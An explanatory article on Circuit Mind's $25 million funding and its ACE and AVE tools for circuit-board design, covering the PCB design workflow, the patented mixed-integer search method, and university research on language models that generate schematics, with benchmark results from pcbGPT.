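# Circuit Mind's $25 million funding and the design of circuit boards with AI

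## What Circuit Mind raised and how a circuit board is designed

Circuit Mind is a London company that makes software for designing printed circuit boards (PCBs), the flat boards that hold a device's electronic components and connect them with copper tracks. Almost every electronic product contains at least one. Engineers still make most of the design decisions and use software mainly to draw the result. Circuit Mind sells two products that automate part of this work. ACE turns an outline of a device into a circuit diagram and a parts list, and AVE checks circuit diagrams for mistakes. On 28 October 2026 the company launched AVE and announced $25 million in funding.

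### The funding

The $25 million covers two rounds. Norwest, an American venture capital firm, led a Series A of $18.5 million, and Circuit Mind also disclosed an earlier seed round led by Third Prime, as Dina reported in *Circuit Mind raises $25m to design and check circuit boards with AI* (2026), so the seed round was $6.5 million. Seed money typically pays for a startup's first product, and a Series A follows once the product has some customers. The company put its total funding to date at $33.4 million, which leaves $8.4 million raised outside these two rounds.

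| Money raised | $ million |
|---|---|
| Series A, led by Norwest | 18.5 |
| Seed round led by Third Prime (25 − 18.5) | about 6.5 |
| Everything before those two rounds (33.4 − 25) | about 8.4 |
| Total | 33.4 |

Anyone comparing the deal with another startup's Series A should therefore use $18.5 million.

The earlier $8.4 million is harder to trace. *Circuit Mind*, a profile by Entrepreneur First, which backed the founders from the start, lists a seed round of $1.95 million and a seed extension of $7 million, both undated. Together they come to $8.95 million, about half a million more than the earlier total. These two rounds still seem more likely to be the earlier money, with the difference due to rounding or exchange rates. The $7 million could instead be the Third Prime round under another name, but then there would be no record of some $6.4 million of the earlier money.

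Circuit Mind also received two smaller sums in 2021. Deeptech Labs' *Circuit Mind* records an investment by the Cambridge startup accelerator. The accelerator usually takes 5 to 20 percent of a company in return for a small investment and a three-month programme, according to Clarke's *AI-for-EDA startup raises funds from Cambridge 'accelerator'*. In June, Technext's *6 Nigerian-led startups get $100k from Google's $2m Black Founders Fund* (2021) listed Circuit Mind among the winners of a Google award. The fund paid up to $100,000 in cash and took no shares, according to Google's *Funding Europe's future with the Black Founders Fund*.

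Existing investors Third Prime, Differential Ventures and Blackhorn Ventures joined the Series A, along with a new investor, Lightscape VC. Dave Zilberman, a general partner at Norwest, is joining Circuit Mind's board. He joined Norwest in 2020 after 15 years at Comcast Ventures, according to Norwest (2020).

Circuit Mind plans to extend its software to more stages of electronics design, expand its sales, engineering and customer success teams, and open a US headquarters, according to Bipsiq's *Circuit Mind Raises $25 Million in Funding, Bringing Total to $33.4 Million* (2026). The obvious candidate for a new stage is layout, the physical arrangement of the board. Clarke reported years ago that the team was working on it, but in early 2024 the company said its platform did not help with layout, according to EEJournal's *From Architecture to PCB Schematic in 60 Seconds!*. The UK company had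 14 employees in the year to April 2025, according to Endole's *Circuit Mind Limited*, a summary of company filings. That count excludes anyone working for the US sister company. Even so, $18.5 million is a lot for an organisation of roughly that size, and most of the growth it is meant to pay for has yet to happen.

### The founders

Tomide Adesanmi, the chief executive, spent four and a half years at the defence company BAE Systems, working on displays that project flight information onto fighter pilots' helmets. He described the job in Differential VC's *On the Record with Tomide Adesanmi, CoFounder & CEO of Circuit Mind*, an interview on an investor's website. In *From architecture to schematic in 60 seconds*, he recalled spending 80 percent of his time there on routine work such as reading component documents, comparing manufacturers' websites and checking distributors' stock. He left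 in 2018 and met Basilio Gentile, who had just finished a PhD at ETH Zurich on mathematical algorithms for complex systems and is now the chief technology officer. They registered the company on 30 May 2018, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for CIRCUIT MIND LIMITED (11389569)*.

In Altium's podcast interview *AI in Electronics Design with Circuit Mind's Tomide Adesanmi* (March 2024), Adesanmi said that the team had spent about four and a half years building the software and had released it to a first customer a year earlier. Clarke reported that, while developing the software, the company also used it to design boards for clients as a service.

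The veteran engineer who wrote the EEJournal article remembers waiting weeks in the early 1990s for a printed data book to arrive by post, only to find that it described the wrong component. Engineers now find the same document in seconds, so Adesanmi's pitch for the new round, quoted by Dina, that "electronics design hasn't changed in 40 years" is wrong if taken literally. But someone still has to read the document, decide whether the part fits, and draw the connections by hand. Circuit Mind wants to automate that part of the work.

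### From requirements to a working board

Suppose a company wants to sell a small temperature sensor for greenhouses. The sensor should take a reading every ten minutes, send it by radio to a base station, and run for two years on three AAA batteries.

The work begins with **requirements**, which Fortune's *Flow Engineering raises $23 million Series A led by Sequoia* (2025) defines as the well-defined needs a physical product must fulfil. For example, a device might have to run for two years on three AAA cells. An engineer can turn that into a number, whereas "long battery life" is too vague to design for. Three such cells in series hold roughly 1,000 milliamp-hours of charge, and two years is 17,520 hours, so the whole device may draw 1,000 ÷ 17,520 = 0.057 milliamps on average, or 57 microamps. Other requirements would set the accuracy, the temperature range, the size of the case and the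 price. Requirements usually change during a project. Flow Engineering, the startup in Fortune's article, built its business on the idea that they should, and Adesanmi names changing requirements, along with errors, as a reason why designs go through the loop so often.

Next the engineer draws a **block diagram**, which shows the functions the device needs and which of them connect. The greenhouse sensor has five blocks: the batteries, a regulator that turns the batteries' falling voltage into a steady one, a temperature sensor, a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip, here with a built-in radio) and an antenna. A line between the sensor and the microcontroller means only that data passes between them. The diagram doesn't yet include part numbers or pins.

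The engineer then chooses the **components**, the parts that will sit on the board. Each component's manufacturer publishes a **datasheet**, a document that describes the part's pins, electrical limits and recommended surrounding circuits. Datasheets can run to thousands of pages, according to Circuit Mind, and there are hundreds of thousands of components to choose from. Adesanmi told Altium that as an engineer he looked at about five datasheets for each block and never felt this was thorough.

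The choices also depend on one another. Three fresh AAA cells give about 4.5 volts. If the microcontroller tolerates at most 3.6 volts, the design needs the regulator, which uses some current even when the device is idle. The sensor has to work at the voltage the regulator supplies and send its data in a form the microcontroller can receive. All of the parts have to be in stock, and preferably still in production in five years. With five candidates for each of four blocks, there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations, too many to compare by hand. With twenty blocks, there are about 95 trillion. An engineer relies on habit and earlier designs to rule out most combinations without examining them. The resulting design usually works, but it may not be the cheapest or smallest one possible.

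This stage produces the **bill of materials**, a list of the exact parts and quantities needed to build the board. The list has more lines than the block diagram has blocks, because most chips also need a few resistors and capacitors. The greenhouse sensor might have five blocks and twenty lines in its bill of materials.

The engineer now draws the **schematic**, the diagram that names every component and shows which pins connect to which, in an **ECAD tool** (electronic computer-aided design) such as Altium Designer, OrCAD or KiCad. The engineer usually lays out the board in the same tool later, and Adesanmi calls the tool the record of the complete design. Companies that sell AI for this work therefore try to deliver their results as ECAD files an engineer can edit.

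Software can also read the schematic's connections as a plain list, the **netlist**. Leaving out the ground connection, the antenna and the capacitors, part of the netlist for the greenhouse sensor would look like this:

| Connection | Pins it joins |
|---|---|
| Battery | positive end of the battery pack; regulator input |
| 2.5-volt supply | regulator output; microcontroller supply; sensor supply; one end of resistors R1 and R2 |
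| Data | microcontroller data pin; sensor data pin; other end of R1 |
| Clock | microcontroller clock pin; sensor clock pin; other end of R2 |

Beginners sometimes forget the two resistors, but the sensor and the microcontroller can't communicate without them, even if all the right pins are connected. On this common kind of two-wire link, the chips can only pull a wire down to zero volts, and the resistors bring it back up.

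Colleagues then **review** the schematic against the datasheets, and the ECAD tool runs an electrical rules check (ERC), an automatic test for general faults such as unconnected pins. The ERC would flag the sensor's supply pin if the engineer forgot to connect it, but it might well miss that R1 and R2 were left out, since no pin would be unconnected. To find that mistake, someone who knows what the datasheet requires has to notice that the resistors are missing.

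The next step is the **layout**, in which an engineer places the components on the board and routes the copper tracks between them. Physical distances matter here, unlike on the schematic. The antenna needs a strip of board free of copper, and the temperature sensor should sit away from the batteries, whose bulk would slow its response to changes in air temperature. A manufacturer then makes the bare boards from the layout files and solders the components on, usually in a small batch of **prototypes**. CircuitHub, for example, which builds anything from one board to 10,000, has a standard turnaround of three days, according to BusinessCloud.

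In the last stage, the **test**, someone powers up the prototype, loads its software, compares its readings with a good thermometer and measures the current it draws. Something is usually wrong, and the design goes back to the stage where the fault arose.

Adesanmi told Differential VC that one pass through the design work takes one to six weeks and that a product needs three to ten passes, for a total of three weeks to more than a year. He estimated that getting a product to market takes 3 to 24 months. These estimates come from someone selling a way to shorten the process, and the ranges are wide enough to fit nearly any project. Repeating the design work is ordinary engineering practice, though, and the number of passes affects the schedule more than the speed of any single stage.

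### What a late error costs

The engineer might check the regulator's voltage and price but miss the line of its datasheet that gives the current it draws itself. If that current were 100 microamps, it would exceed the 57 microamps allowed for the entire device, and the regulator alone would empty the batteries in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

If a reviewer spots this on the schematic, changing the part number and perhaps redrawing the symbol takes minutes. If nobody does, the prototype appears to work, reading the right temperature and reaching the base station by radio. The fault shows only when someone measures the standby current, and because that measurement is a total, an engineer still has to find the component responsible. A suitable replacement may have its pins in a different order, which means changing the schematic, moving parts and tracks in the layout, ordering new boards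 and components, waiting for assembly, and repeating the tests, including those the first board passed.

Engineers call such a new manufacturing run a **respin**. Adesanmi told Altium that each one adds about a month, and that as a designer he never saw a design come out right the first time. He worked on displays for fighter jets, which are much harder to design than a greenhouse sensor, so his experience may not apply to simple boards. He also counts redesigns that were due more to bad luck than error, where a component became unavailable and the team had to use another.

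Since CircuitHub takes three days, manufacturing can be a small part of the month. The rest presumably goes on finding the fault, reworking the design, getting parts and testing again. A faster factory will not shorten those steps.

The cost of a respin depends on the board and on how many people are waiting for it. For a small product, staff time usually costs more than hardware. If two engineers cost their employer $10,000 a month each (an invented but plausible figure), a month's delay costs $20,000 in salaries, while ten prototypes of the greenhouse sensor might cost a few hundred dollars. For a large board full of expensive chips, the hardware itself becomes a serious loss. If testing misses the fault and the company has already sold 10,000 units, it faces returns and replacements on top of the redesign.

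An engineer can often keep testing a faulty prototype without an immediate respin, by cutting a track and soldering on a wire or by working around the fault in software. The permanent repair then waits for the next version, which the team may have been planning anyway. Catching an error on the schematic with a tool like AVE therefore saves a month only if the error would otherwise have reached the board and required an extra run.

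### Boards and chips

Circuit Mind's founders model their approach on chip design, which has been far more automated than board design for decades. A chip designer works within a single piece of silicon and describes the desired behaviour in a language similar to a programming language. Software then works out which logic gates, the basic switches of digital electronics, will produce that behaviour. Adesanmi credits Synopsys with the first of these tools, called logic synthesis tools, and argues that board design today is about where chip design was in the 1980s, just before they arrived.

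Chip designers also had a stronger reason to automate. A first batch of an advanced chip can cost millions of dollars and take months, so they check as much as they can in advance. ScOp Venture Capital's *Alpha Design / ChipAgents Investment Memo* describes how they simulate the logic, then test for power use, interference and other physical effects, and then iterate before any wafer goes into production. A board engineer who can get a prototype within days has less need for a complete simulation, and building the board is often the quickest way to find out whether it works.

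The comparison is weaker when it comes to the parts and data available to the software. Logic synthesis draws on a limited library of building blocks, which the chip's manufacturer describes in a form that software can read. A board engineer chooses among hundreds of thousands of finished products from competing companies, and the authoritative description of each is a datasheet written for people, full of footnotes, graphs and exceptions. Adesanmi acknowledged to Differential VC that component data has to become digital before machines can do most of the hard work. Somebody therefore has to turn the datasheets into reliable data before anything like synthesis can work for boards, and a mistake in that data can end up in every design that uses the part.

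## Turning requirements into parts and a schematic with ACE

ACE starts from a block diagram, so its schematic depends on what people have already decided the device must do. If those decisions were vague, ACE can still produce a complete schematic, but it may be for the wrong product.

Electronic Specifier's *AI schematic generation shifts the engineering bottleneck to verification* uses a small battery-powered audio recorder as an example. The brief specified continuous speech capture, local storage, "real-time transcription" and synchronisation with a phone. The draft design has sensible blocks and real part numbers, including a flash memory chip that holds 1 gigabit, or 134,217,728 bytes. Speech sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits (two bytes) per sample fills 32,000 bytes a second, so the chip can hold about 70 minutes of uncompressed speech, or slightly less after file system overhead.

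Seventy minutes is plenty for dictating notes, but recording an eight-hour shift would take seven such chips. Compressed speech might take 3,000 bytes a second, and at that rate one chip would last more than 12 hours. However, the processor would have to compress the sound as it arrived, which takes working memory and power. Nobody can therefore choose the memory until the brief includes both the recording time and the encoding.

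"Real-time transcription" is even vaguer. The recorder might turn speech into text itself, stream the sound to a phone, or send it to a cloud service, and each option needs a different processor and battery and uses the radio differently. An engineer drawing the schematic by hand would probably get stuck and ask somebody which was meant. Software can fill the gap with an assumption and produce a schematic that looks just as finished.

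### From blocks to an exported schematic

Adesanmi demonstrated ACE during the 2024 interview with Altium. An engineer searches a list of functional blocks, such as an accelerometer, a flash memory or a temperature sensor, and drags the ones the device needs onto the diagram. After linking the blocks, the engineer can specify how they connect, for instance over SPI (a common link between chips), or leave the choice to ACE.

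The engineer then sets requirements for each block, in as much or as little detail as they like. An accelerometer has dozens of parameters, but the engineer might set only the number of axes. For a microcontroller, according to EEJournal, the engineer can set no requirements, ask for a 32-bit data bus or a preferred manufacturer, or specify one exact part in one exact package. A company that has already written software for a particular processor would specify that part and leave the rest open. The engineer can also combine functions. In the demonstration, Adesanmi put Bluetooth and Wi-Fi into one module, so ACE had to find a single component for both.

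He also asked for a flash memory of at least 32 megabytes. Any chip of that size would have met the requirement, even though it would hold only about 17 minutes of speech from the audio recorder, so the engineer still has to convert minutes of speech into megabytes.

Users then set sliders for how much weight ACE gives to cost, size, power and availability. Filters restrict the search to parts in stock, either today or at a future date, and to distributors chosen from a list of more than 300. The order quantity also matters, because component prices fall with volume.

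The engineer then clicks a button to generate the schematic. On his first attempt, Adesanmi set a requirement that no component could meet, and ACE warned him. He changed the manufacturer and started again. A run takes one to ten minutes, despite the "60 seconds" in the company's slogan. Ten runs can be done in parallel.

Adesanmi had prepared three designs for comparison. The parts for the cheapest cost $13. The version optimised for power cost twice as much but used 95 percent less power, about 14 milliwatts. That saving matters little for a product that plugs into the wall, but a battery-powered one may need it. Adesanmi's example was a different device from the greenhouse sensor, whose three AAA cells would run out in under two weeks at 14 milliwatts. Moving a slider towards low power does not guarantee that a design will fit its power budget.

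At the Embedded World trade fair in 2025, the company showed a similar comparison, in which one version cost 60 percent less but used slightly more power, according to Electromaker's *Circuit Mind Turns Block Diagrams into Schematics Fast*. In an interview for New Electronics' *Designing reliable electronics in just seconds*, Adesanmi recommended making at least four iterations of a design, which seems sensible when each one takes minutes.

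In the Altium demonstration, ACE chose some unavailable components when it ran without the stock filter. With the filter on, it found at least 100 of every part, though for one regulator it had to combine the stock of three distributors.

ACE delivers the schematic and bill of materials with purchasing information, estimates of board area and power, a verification report and engineering notes. The notes list the assumptions that the algorithms made. An engineer should probably read them first, since the algorithms may have filled a gap in the brief with an assumption. The engineer then exports the design to an ECAD tool such as Altium Designer, OrCAD or DipTrace. The export contains the schematic, the symbols and "sometimes footprints", which are the patterns of copper pads that hold the parts. Someone has to find or draw any missing footprints before the layout.

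Some customers use ACE to prepare quotations before they have won a project. Adesanmi said that when a client asked a design firm or contract manufacturer whether it could meet a target price, the usual answer was "I don't know" until someone had done two or three weeks of work. Quoting may be the safest use of the tool, because a quotation needs only an approximate list of parts and the firm can correct a mistake before anyone builds a board.

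### Component models, live prices and the patent

ACE needs data about parts to compare them. In 2024 Circuit Mind called its library of component models COMMODORE. EEJournal described the models as digital twins that capture anything an engineer can read in a datasheet. That is a broad claim, and a model could be useful with much less. A model of a temperature sensor, for example, would need the supply voltage, current, size, communication links, the pins for each link, and the supporting parts the manufacturer requires.

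Prices, stock levels and life-cycle status (whether the manufacturer still recommends the part for new designs) change too often for a fixed library to stay current. ACE gets them from Nexar, a commercial data service, in near real time.

The most detailed public account of the search is the company's patent application, *Computer-implemented circuit schematic design* (2023). The United States granted the patent on 30 July 2024 as number 12050847, with co-founder Basilio Gentile among seven inventors, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*. The product may have changed since, but the steps in the application match what Adesanmi showed.

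For each block, the method looks up candidate parts in a database and groups them into a "filter". The finished design must use exactly one candidate from each filter. For each line in the block diagram, the method creates one or more "arcs", which are possible connections between interfaces on different parts. Two interfaces can connect only if the database lists their types as compatible.

The application gives the example of a microcontroller linked to an accelerometer and a magnetometer (a sensor that measures magnetic fields). The database holds two candidates for the microcontroller, three for the accelerometer and one for the magnetometer, so there are 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 combinations. The magnetometer communicates through a UART, a simple serial link, which only the second microcontroller has. The method must therefore choose that microcontroller, even if it costs more, which leaves only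 the accelerometer to choose.

The method also has to choose which pins to connect. The two-wire link in the greenhouse sensor needs a data pin and a clock pin, and a microcontroller may offer several physical pins for each. The database records which combinations work. Once the method has picked a combination, it has enough information for a netlist, and software can draw the schematic.

The application turns all of this into a **mixed-integer linear program**, in which some variables must be whole numbers and every rule is a simple sum. Here most variables are 1 if the design uses a part or connection and 0 if it doesn't. The application names CBC, Gurobi, CPLEX and SCIP, which are standard programs for solving such problems. Airlines use the same kind of software to schedule crews. Circuit Mind's own contribution is the component data and the method of translating circuit design into this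 form. Adesanmi's remark that a run needs only a very small cloud server fits this account.

ACE also adds the parts that a block diagram leaves out, such as the pull-up resistors that the greenhouse sensor's two-wire link needs, capacitors that steady the supply at each chip, crystals that keep time, and level translators, which let chips with different signal voltages communicate. The company says ACE does not rely on ready-made reference designs, but the patent application describes modules that an engineer defines in advance, such as a microcontroller with its power converter, which the search can use as a single candidate. If ACE works this way, part of its circuit knowledge is engineers' work stored in a database, and an error in a module would spread the same way as an error in a component model.

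Circuit Mind first concentrated on the digital portions of designs, its team told EEJournal. ACE gained the ability to generate power architectures from scratch in 2025, according to Electronic Specifier's *Circuit Mind enable architecture to power design in 60 seconds* (2025). The company also calls this capability PACE. The engineer enters the input voltages, the output voltages and the current that each supply must deliver, and PACE chooses the regulators and the components around them. PACE also works out the quiescent current, which the regulator itself consumes, according to the company's description in Designing Electronics' *PACE auto generates optimal power architectures in seconds*. This current drained the greenhouse sensor's batteries too soon. A search that includes it can avoid that regulator, but only if the engineer has given power some weight or set a limit. With the cost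 slider at 100 percent, the search might choose the same regulator again.

### Why the cheapest parts may not make the cheapest board

The following example illustrates constrained search in general, using invented parts and prices. Suppose a board has eight blocks and the library has 50 candidates for each. There are 50⁸ combinations, or about 39 trillion. A computer that tested a million every second would need about 15 months to test them all.

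Solvers finish sooner because they can rule out large groups of combinations at once. Suppose the solver has found a valid board for $9.00 and next tries a microcontroller that costs $6.00. If the cheapest parts for the other seven blocks add up to $3.50, no board with this microcontroller can cost less than $9.50. The solver can discard all 781 billion combinations that contain it without checking each one.

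Claims about the number of combinations are therefore less impressive than they sound, and they are not evidence that the chosen circuit works. Adesanmi told Altium to imagine all the grains of sand on Earth, times a hundred. A board with 13 blocks and 50 candidates for each has more combinations than that, by a common rough estimate of the amount of sand.

Now take just two of the blocks, a microcontroller and a sensor. Microcontroller M₁ costs $2.00 and uses 1.8-volt signals, while M₂ costs $2.50 and uses 3.3-volt signals. Sensor A costs $1.00 and needs 3.3 volts. Sensor B costs $1.20 and needs 1.8 volts. If the voltages differ, the board needs a translator for $0.40. (Assume that the board has both supply voltages anyway.)

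| Microcontroller | Sensor | Translator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁, $2.00 | A, $1.00 | $0.40 | $3.40 |
| M₁, $2.00 | B, $1.20 | none | **$3.20** |
| M₂, $2.50 | A, $1.00 | none | $3.50 |
| M₂, $2.50 | B, $1.20 | $0.40 | $4.10 |

An engineer who picked the cheapest part for each block would choose M₁ and A and pay $3.40, which is more than the board would cost with the more expensive sensor.

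Adding a third block can reverse this choice. Suppose the board also needs a memory, either C (3.3 volts, $0.80) or D (1.8 volts, $1.30), and one translator has enough channels for both the sensor and the memory. The cheapest board now uses M₁, A, C and the translator, at $4.20. Using sensor B and memory D to avoid the translator would cost $4.50. Sensor A is the right choice again because the memory makes the translator worthwhile, so no rule of thumb about sensors alone would get both cases right.

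To give the two-block problem to a solver, let each letter equal 1 if the board contains that part and 0 if it doesn't, with T for the translator. The solver then has to make this sum as small as possible:

2.00 M₁ + 2.50 M₂ + 1.00 A + 1.20 B + 0.40 T

It must also obey four constraints:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M₁ + M₂ = 1 | Use exactly one microcontroller |
| A + B = 1 | Use exactly one sensor |
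| T ≥ M₁ + A − 1 | M₁ and A together need the translator |
| T ≥ M₂ + B − 1 | M₂ and B together need the translator |

If the board contains both M₁ and A, the third line becomes T ≥ 1, so the solver has to include the translator and count its cost. Otherwise the line has no effect. If two parts could not work together at all, a constraint such as M₂ + B ≤ 1 would rule out using both.

Cost is rarely the only concern, so the patent application uses a weighted objective:

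minimise (price weight × total price) + (size weight × total size) + (power weight × total power)

The three totals have different units, so the weights act as exchange rates between them. In the Altium demonstration, an extra $13 saved at least 200 milliwatts, or very roughly 6 cents per milliwatt. The search would select the low-power design if the weights set the value of a milliwatt at 10 cents, and the cheaper design if they set it at 1 cent. Few engineers know their exchange rate in advance, which is a good reason to generate several options and compare the figures.

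Weights can also miss the board an engineer needs. Suppose there are three possible boards: one costs $10 and uses 100 milliwatts, one costs $16 and uses 60, and one costs $20 and uses 10. No setting of the cost and power weights will select the $16 board, because the $10 board scores better if a milliwatt is worth less than 15 cents, and the $20 board scores better if it is worth more than 8 cents. But if the device must stay below 70 milliwatts, the $16 board is the cheapest one that qualifies. The patent's method can handle this because it also accepts minimum and maximum values for totals such as price and size. When a requirement contains a number, an engineer should enter it as a limit if the tool allows it, and use the sliders for preferences.

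### What a deterministic search guarantees

In 2024 Circuit Mind contrasted ACE with chatbots. EEJournal printed the company's answer to whether the platform used AI, which was that deterministic algorithms generate the circuit, while machine learning and language models only helped to build the component models, under "rigorous human supervision". A launch notice by West (2024), *Architecture to circuit schematics in 60 seconds*, promised "No hallucinations, no stochastic guesses". Adesanmi had gone further in the New Electronics interview, calling the designs "mathematically generated and error-free".

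In October 2026, Dina gave a different account, reporting that the platform now combines AI agents with a "patented, physics-based decision engine" and each customer's engineering rules. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reacting to their results. The decision engine is presumably the search in the patent. The agents certainly work in AVE, but it is less clear whether they also take part in ACE's design work. If an agent only helped to turn a written brief into a block diagram, the later search would be as repeatable as before, although the agent might misread the brief. If agents could change the circuit after the search, the promise from 2024 would no longer cover the result. Buyers should ask Circuit Mind which of these applies.

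The term "physics-based" only loosely describes the method in the patent application, which mostly adds up prices, sizes and power and looks up which interfaces are compatible. The company may be referring to the power supply calculations, such as those for inductor values and voltage ripple, which fit the term better.

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs give the same output. The inputs include prices and stock, so an unchanged block diagram may lead to a different board next week. To reproduce a design later, a team has to keep that data as well as the diagram.

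If the solver runs to the end, it also guarantees that the design obeys every constraint in the model and that no other combination of the available candidates scores better. If it stops at a time limit, it returns the best design it has found so far, which may not be the best possible. When nothing satisfies the constraints, the patent's method reports that no solution exists. This is an advantage over having a language model write the schematic, since a language model may produce a plausible circuit even when no design meets the constraints.

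A design can still contain errors. According to the patent application, which is worded more carefully than the interview, putting all the weight on cost gives the cheapest possible result "given the available parts and the constraints". Suppose the library wrongly lists sensor A as a 1.8-volt part. The solver would then combine it with M₁, leave out the translator and arrive at $3.00, less than the correct answer of $3.20. On the finished board, the sensor and the microcontroller might not be able to communicate. Because the search is deterministic, it would repeat this mistake every time.

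In this example, the search chose the part because of the error. A search for the best score tends to select parts whose models make them look better than they are. If one model in 100 had such an error, an engineer who picked eight parts without regard to those errors would have about an 8 percent chance of including a bad one. A search over eight blocks with 50 candidates each would compare 400 models, and about four of them would have an undeserved advantage. Human supervision of the models therefore matters more than the choice of solver. Circuit Mind described that supervision in 2024 but gave no error rate.

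Adesanmi told New Electronics that ACE runs a series of independent rule checks on each design. Those checks would miss the sensor's wrong voltage if they read it from the same component model. A person or a tool such as AVE has to check the datasheet to catch the error.

Missing data can do harm too. If a part is absent from the library, ACE can't choose it, and the customer may pay a little more than necessary. A missing property is more dangerous than a missing part. In the audio recorder, the battery might handle the average current, but a short burst of current drawn by the radio or the memory might pull the supply voltage out of tolerance. A search that only adds up average power would accept that design. Electronic Specifier also points out that parts in the same family can have different pin arrangements, depending on the last few characters of the part number, so a model has to match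 the exact part the company will order.

An engineer can guard against such errors in a schematic from ACE by reading the datasheets for the eight chosen parts rather than all 400. It makes sense to start with any part that beat the alternatives by a surprising margin.

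## Having a language model write the schematic

ACE's search can only combine parts and connections already in its database. A language model can start from a request in plain English, read the datasheet of an unfamiliar part and write a complete circuit. The circuit isn't guaranteed to work, so much of the research on this method is about catching and repairing the model's mistakes. University groups published several such systems in 2026, with more detailed test results than Circuit Mind has released for ACE.

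### Circuits as code

Language models are better with text than with drawings such as schematics. They are especially good at Python, a programming language with a huge amount of public code to learn from. Public data on board design is scarce by comparison, according to *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce, 2026). Most of these systems therefore have the model write a short program that describes the circuit. Running the program produces a netlist, and other software turns that into a schematic.

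SKiDL, an open-source Python package, is one common way to write such programs. In SKiDL, the two-wire link of the greenhouse sensor might look like this:

```python
supply, data, clock = Net("2V5"), Net("DATA"), Net("CLOCK")
r1 = Part("Device", "R", value="10k")
r2 = Part("Device", "R", value="10k")
supply += r1[1], r2[1]
data += mcu["SDA"], sensor["SDA"], r1[2]
clock += mcu["SCL"], sensor["SCL"], r2[2]
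```

`Net` creates a connection, `Part` takes a component from a library, and `+=` attaches pins to a connection. Earlier lines would have defined the microcontroller and the sensor. If the model left out both resistors, the program would still run and produce a tidy schematic, but the sensor couldn't communicate.

Other systems use their own versions of circuit code. The code in *SchGen* (2026) also gives the position and rotation of each symbol, so it describes the drawing as well as the connections. Although designing a new circuit is harder, models can read finished ones in text form quite well. *PCB-QA* (Srinivasan and Turnbull, June 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly answered 93 percent of questions about board designs given as structured text.

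### How pcbGPT builds a schematic

*pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the sensor maker Bosch Sensortec that turns a written request into a KiCad schematic.

If someone asked pcbGPT for the greenhouse sensor, the model would first work out which blocks the device needs and then search KiCad's parts library for each one. The search returns the exact names of matching parts, their pins and their possible footprints. It doesn't return prices or stock levels, so pcbGPT can't weigh costs as ACE does.

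For an unfamiliar part, pcbGPT then finds the datasheet and converts every page to an image. A language model reads the images and text in batches of up to 45 pages and summarises how the pins behave, which supporting parts the chip requires, and what its limits are. A 200-page datasheet takes five batches, and the model merges the results into one summary. If this fails, pcbGPT reports the part as unavailable so the model can pick another one instead of guessing.

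Next the model writes the circuit code, and pcbGPT runs it. King and colleagues designed their own circuit language, partly to get more helpful error messages than SKiDL's. For instance, if the code refers to a pin that doesn't exist, the error message lists the pins that do. Once the code runs, pcbGPT does an electrical rules check (ERC).

A circuit that passes goes to a second AI agent, which compares it with the request and the datasheet summaries. This agent looks for mistakes an ERC can't find, such as missing pull-up resistors or swapped data wires. It sends a list of problems back to the first agent, which revises the code. The loop continues until the circuit passes every check or the agents reach a limit on the number of rounds.

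In the tests, the same model summarised the datasheets, wrote the schematic and reviewed it. If it overlooked the pull-up resistors while summarising the sensor's datasheet, the reviewing agent would probably overlook them too.

### Twenty tasks and 400 circuits

King and colleagues tested four models on 20 tasks, running each task five times per model, for a total of 400 circuits. The smallest task was a filter with two components, and the largest was a motion logger with 34. Some requests named the main part. One asked for a 12-volt to 5-volt converter "using the TPS5430", so the model didn't have to choose a regulator.

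A program compared each circuit with a reference design that the model had not seen. A circuit passed only if it matched exactly, apart from variations the researchers allowed in advance, such as interchangeable pins on a microcontroller. The results use two measures. **Pass@1** is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, averaged over the runs. **Pass@5** is the share it solves in at least one of five attempts. Each attempt is a full pcbGPT run, including all its repairs.

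| Tasks | GPT-5.3-Codex | Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (4), pass@1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Easy (4), pass@1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Medium (7), pass@1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Hard (5), pass@1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| All 20, pass@1 | **0.90** | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| All 20, pass@5 | **1.00** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The choice of model mattered little on simple circuits but a lot on hard ones. GPT-5.3-Codex came out only a few months after GPT-5.1 but scored six times as high on hard tasks. All four models are now old, so these scores from the first half of 2026 probably understate what the same system could do with today's models.

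An expert also judged all 400 circuits and agreed with the program on 97.5 percent of them. The expert accepted every circuit that matched its reference, plus ten that didn't, so the exact-match rule was slightly too strict. The expert judged that 8 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's circuits would not work.

The expert rejected 115 circuits across the four models, many of them for more than one fault:

| Fault | Circuits |
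|---|---|
| A supporting part is missing, unnecessary or of the wrong type | 68 |
| A connection between sections of the circuit is wrong | 46 |
| A supporting part has the wrong value | 39 |
| The circuit around one chip is wrong, such as a reversed part | 31 |
| A chip has the wrong settings | 26 |

Most of these circuits had a sensible overall plan, which makes them useful as drafts but also makes their mistakes harder to notice. If a reference design had 20 components and 60 connected pins, a copy missing only two pull-up resistors would have 18 components and 56 connected pins. King and colleagues' similarity formula gives that copy 0.95 out of 1, although two of its chips can't communicate. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex's average similarity rounds to 1.00, even though 28 percent of its circuits failed to match.

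Tasks with more components had higher failure rates, with a correlation of 0.86. The median failed run used about 355,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that the model reads or writes), compared with 135,000 for the median working run. An unusually long run is therefore a reason to check the result more carefully.

### PCBSchemaGen's checker

An AI reviewer can miss the same things as the AI designer. *PCBSchemaGen*, from the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University, uses ordinary software as the checker instead. Zou, Han and colleagues (2026) first posted the method in February and tested a revised version in April.

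The checker needs machine-readable facts about each chip. A language model reads the datasheet and gives every pin one of 32 roles, such as supply, ground or logic output. It also fills in simple rules, such as that the supply and ground pins must not share a connection. These facts and rules form a **knowledge graph**, a network linking parts, pins and rules. Each chip's entry is only about 300 tokens long, and the model that writes the circuit receives the entries it needs.

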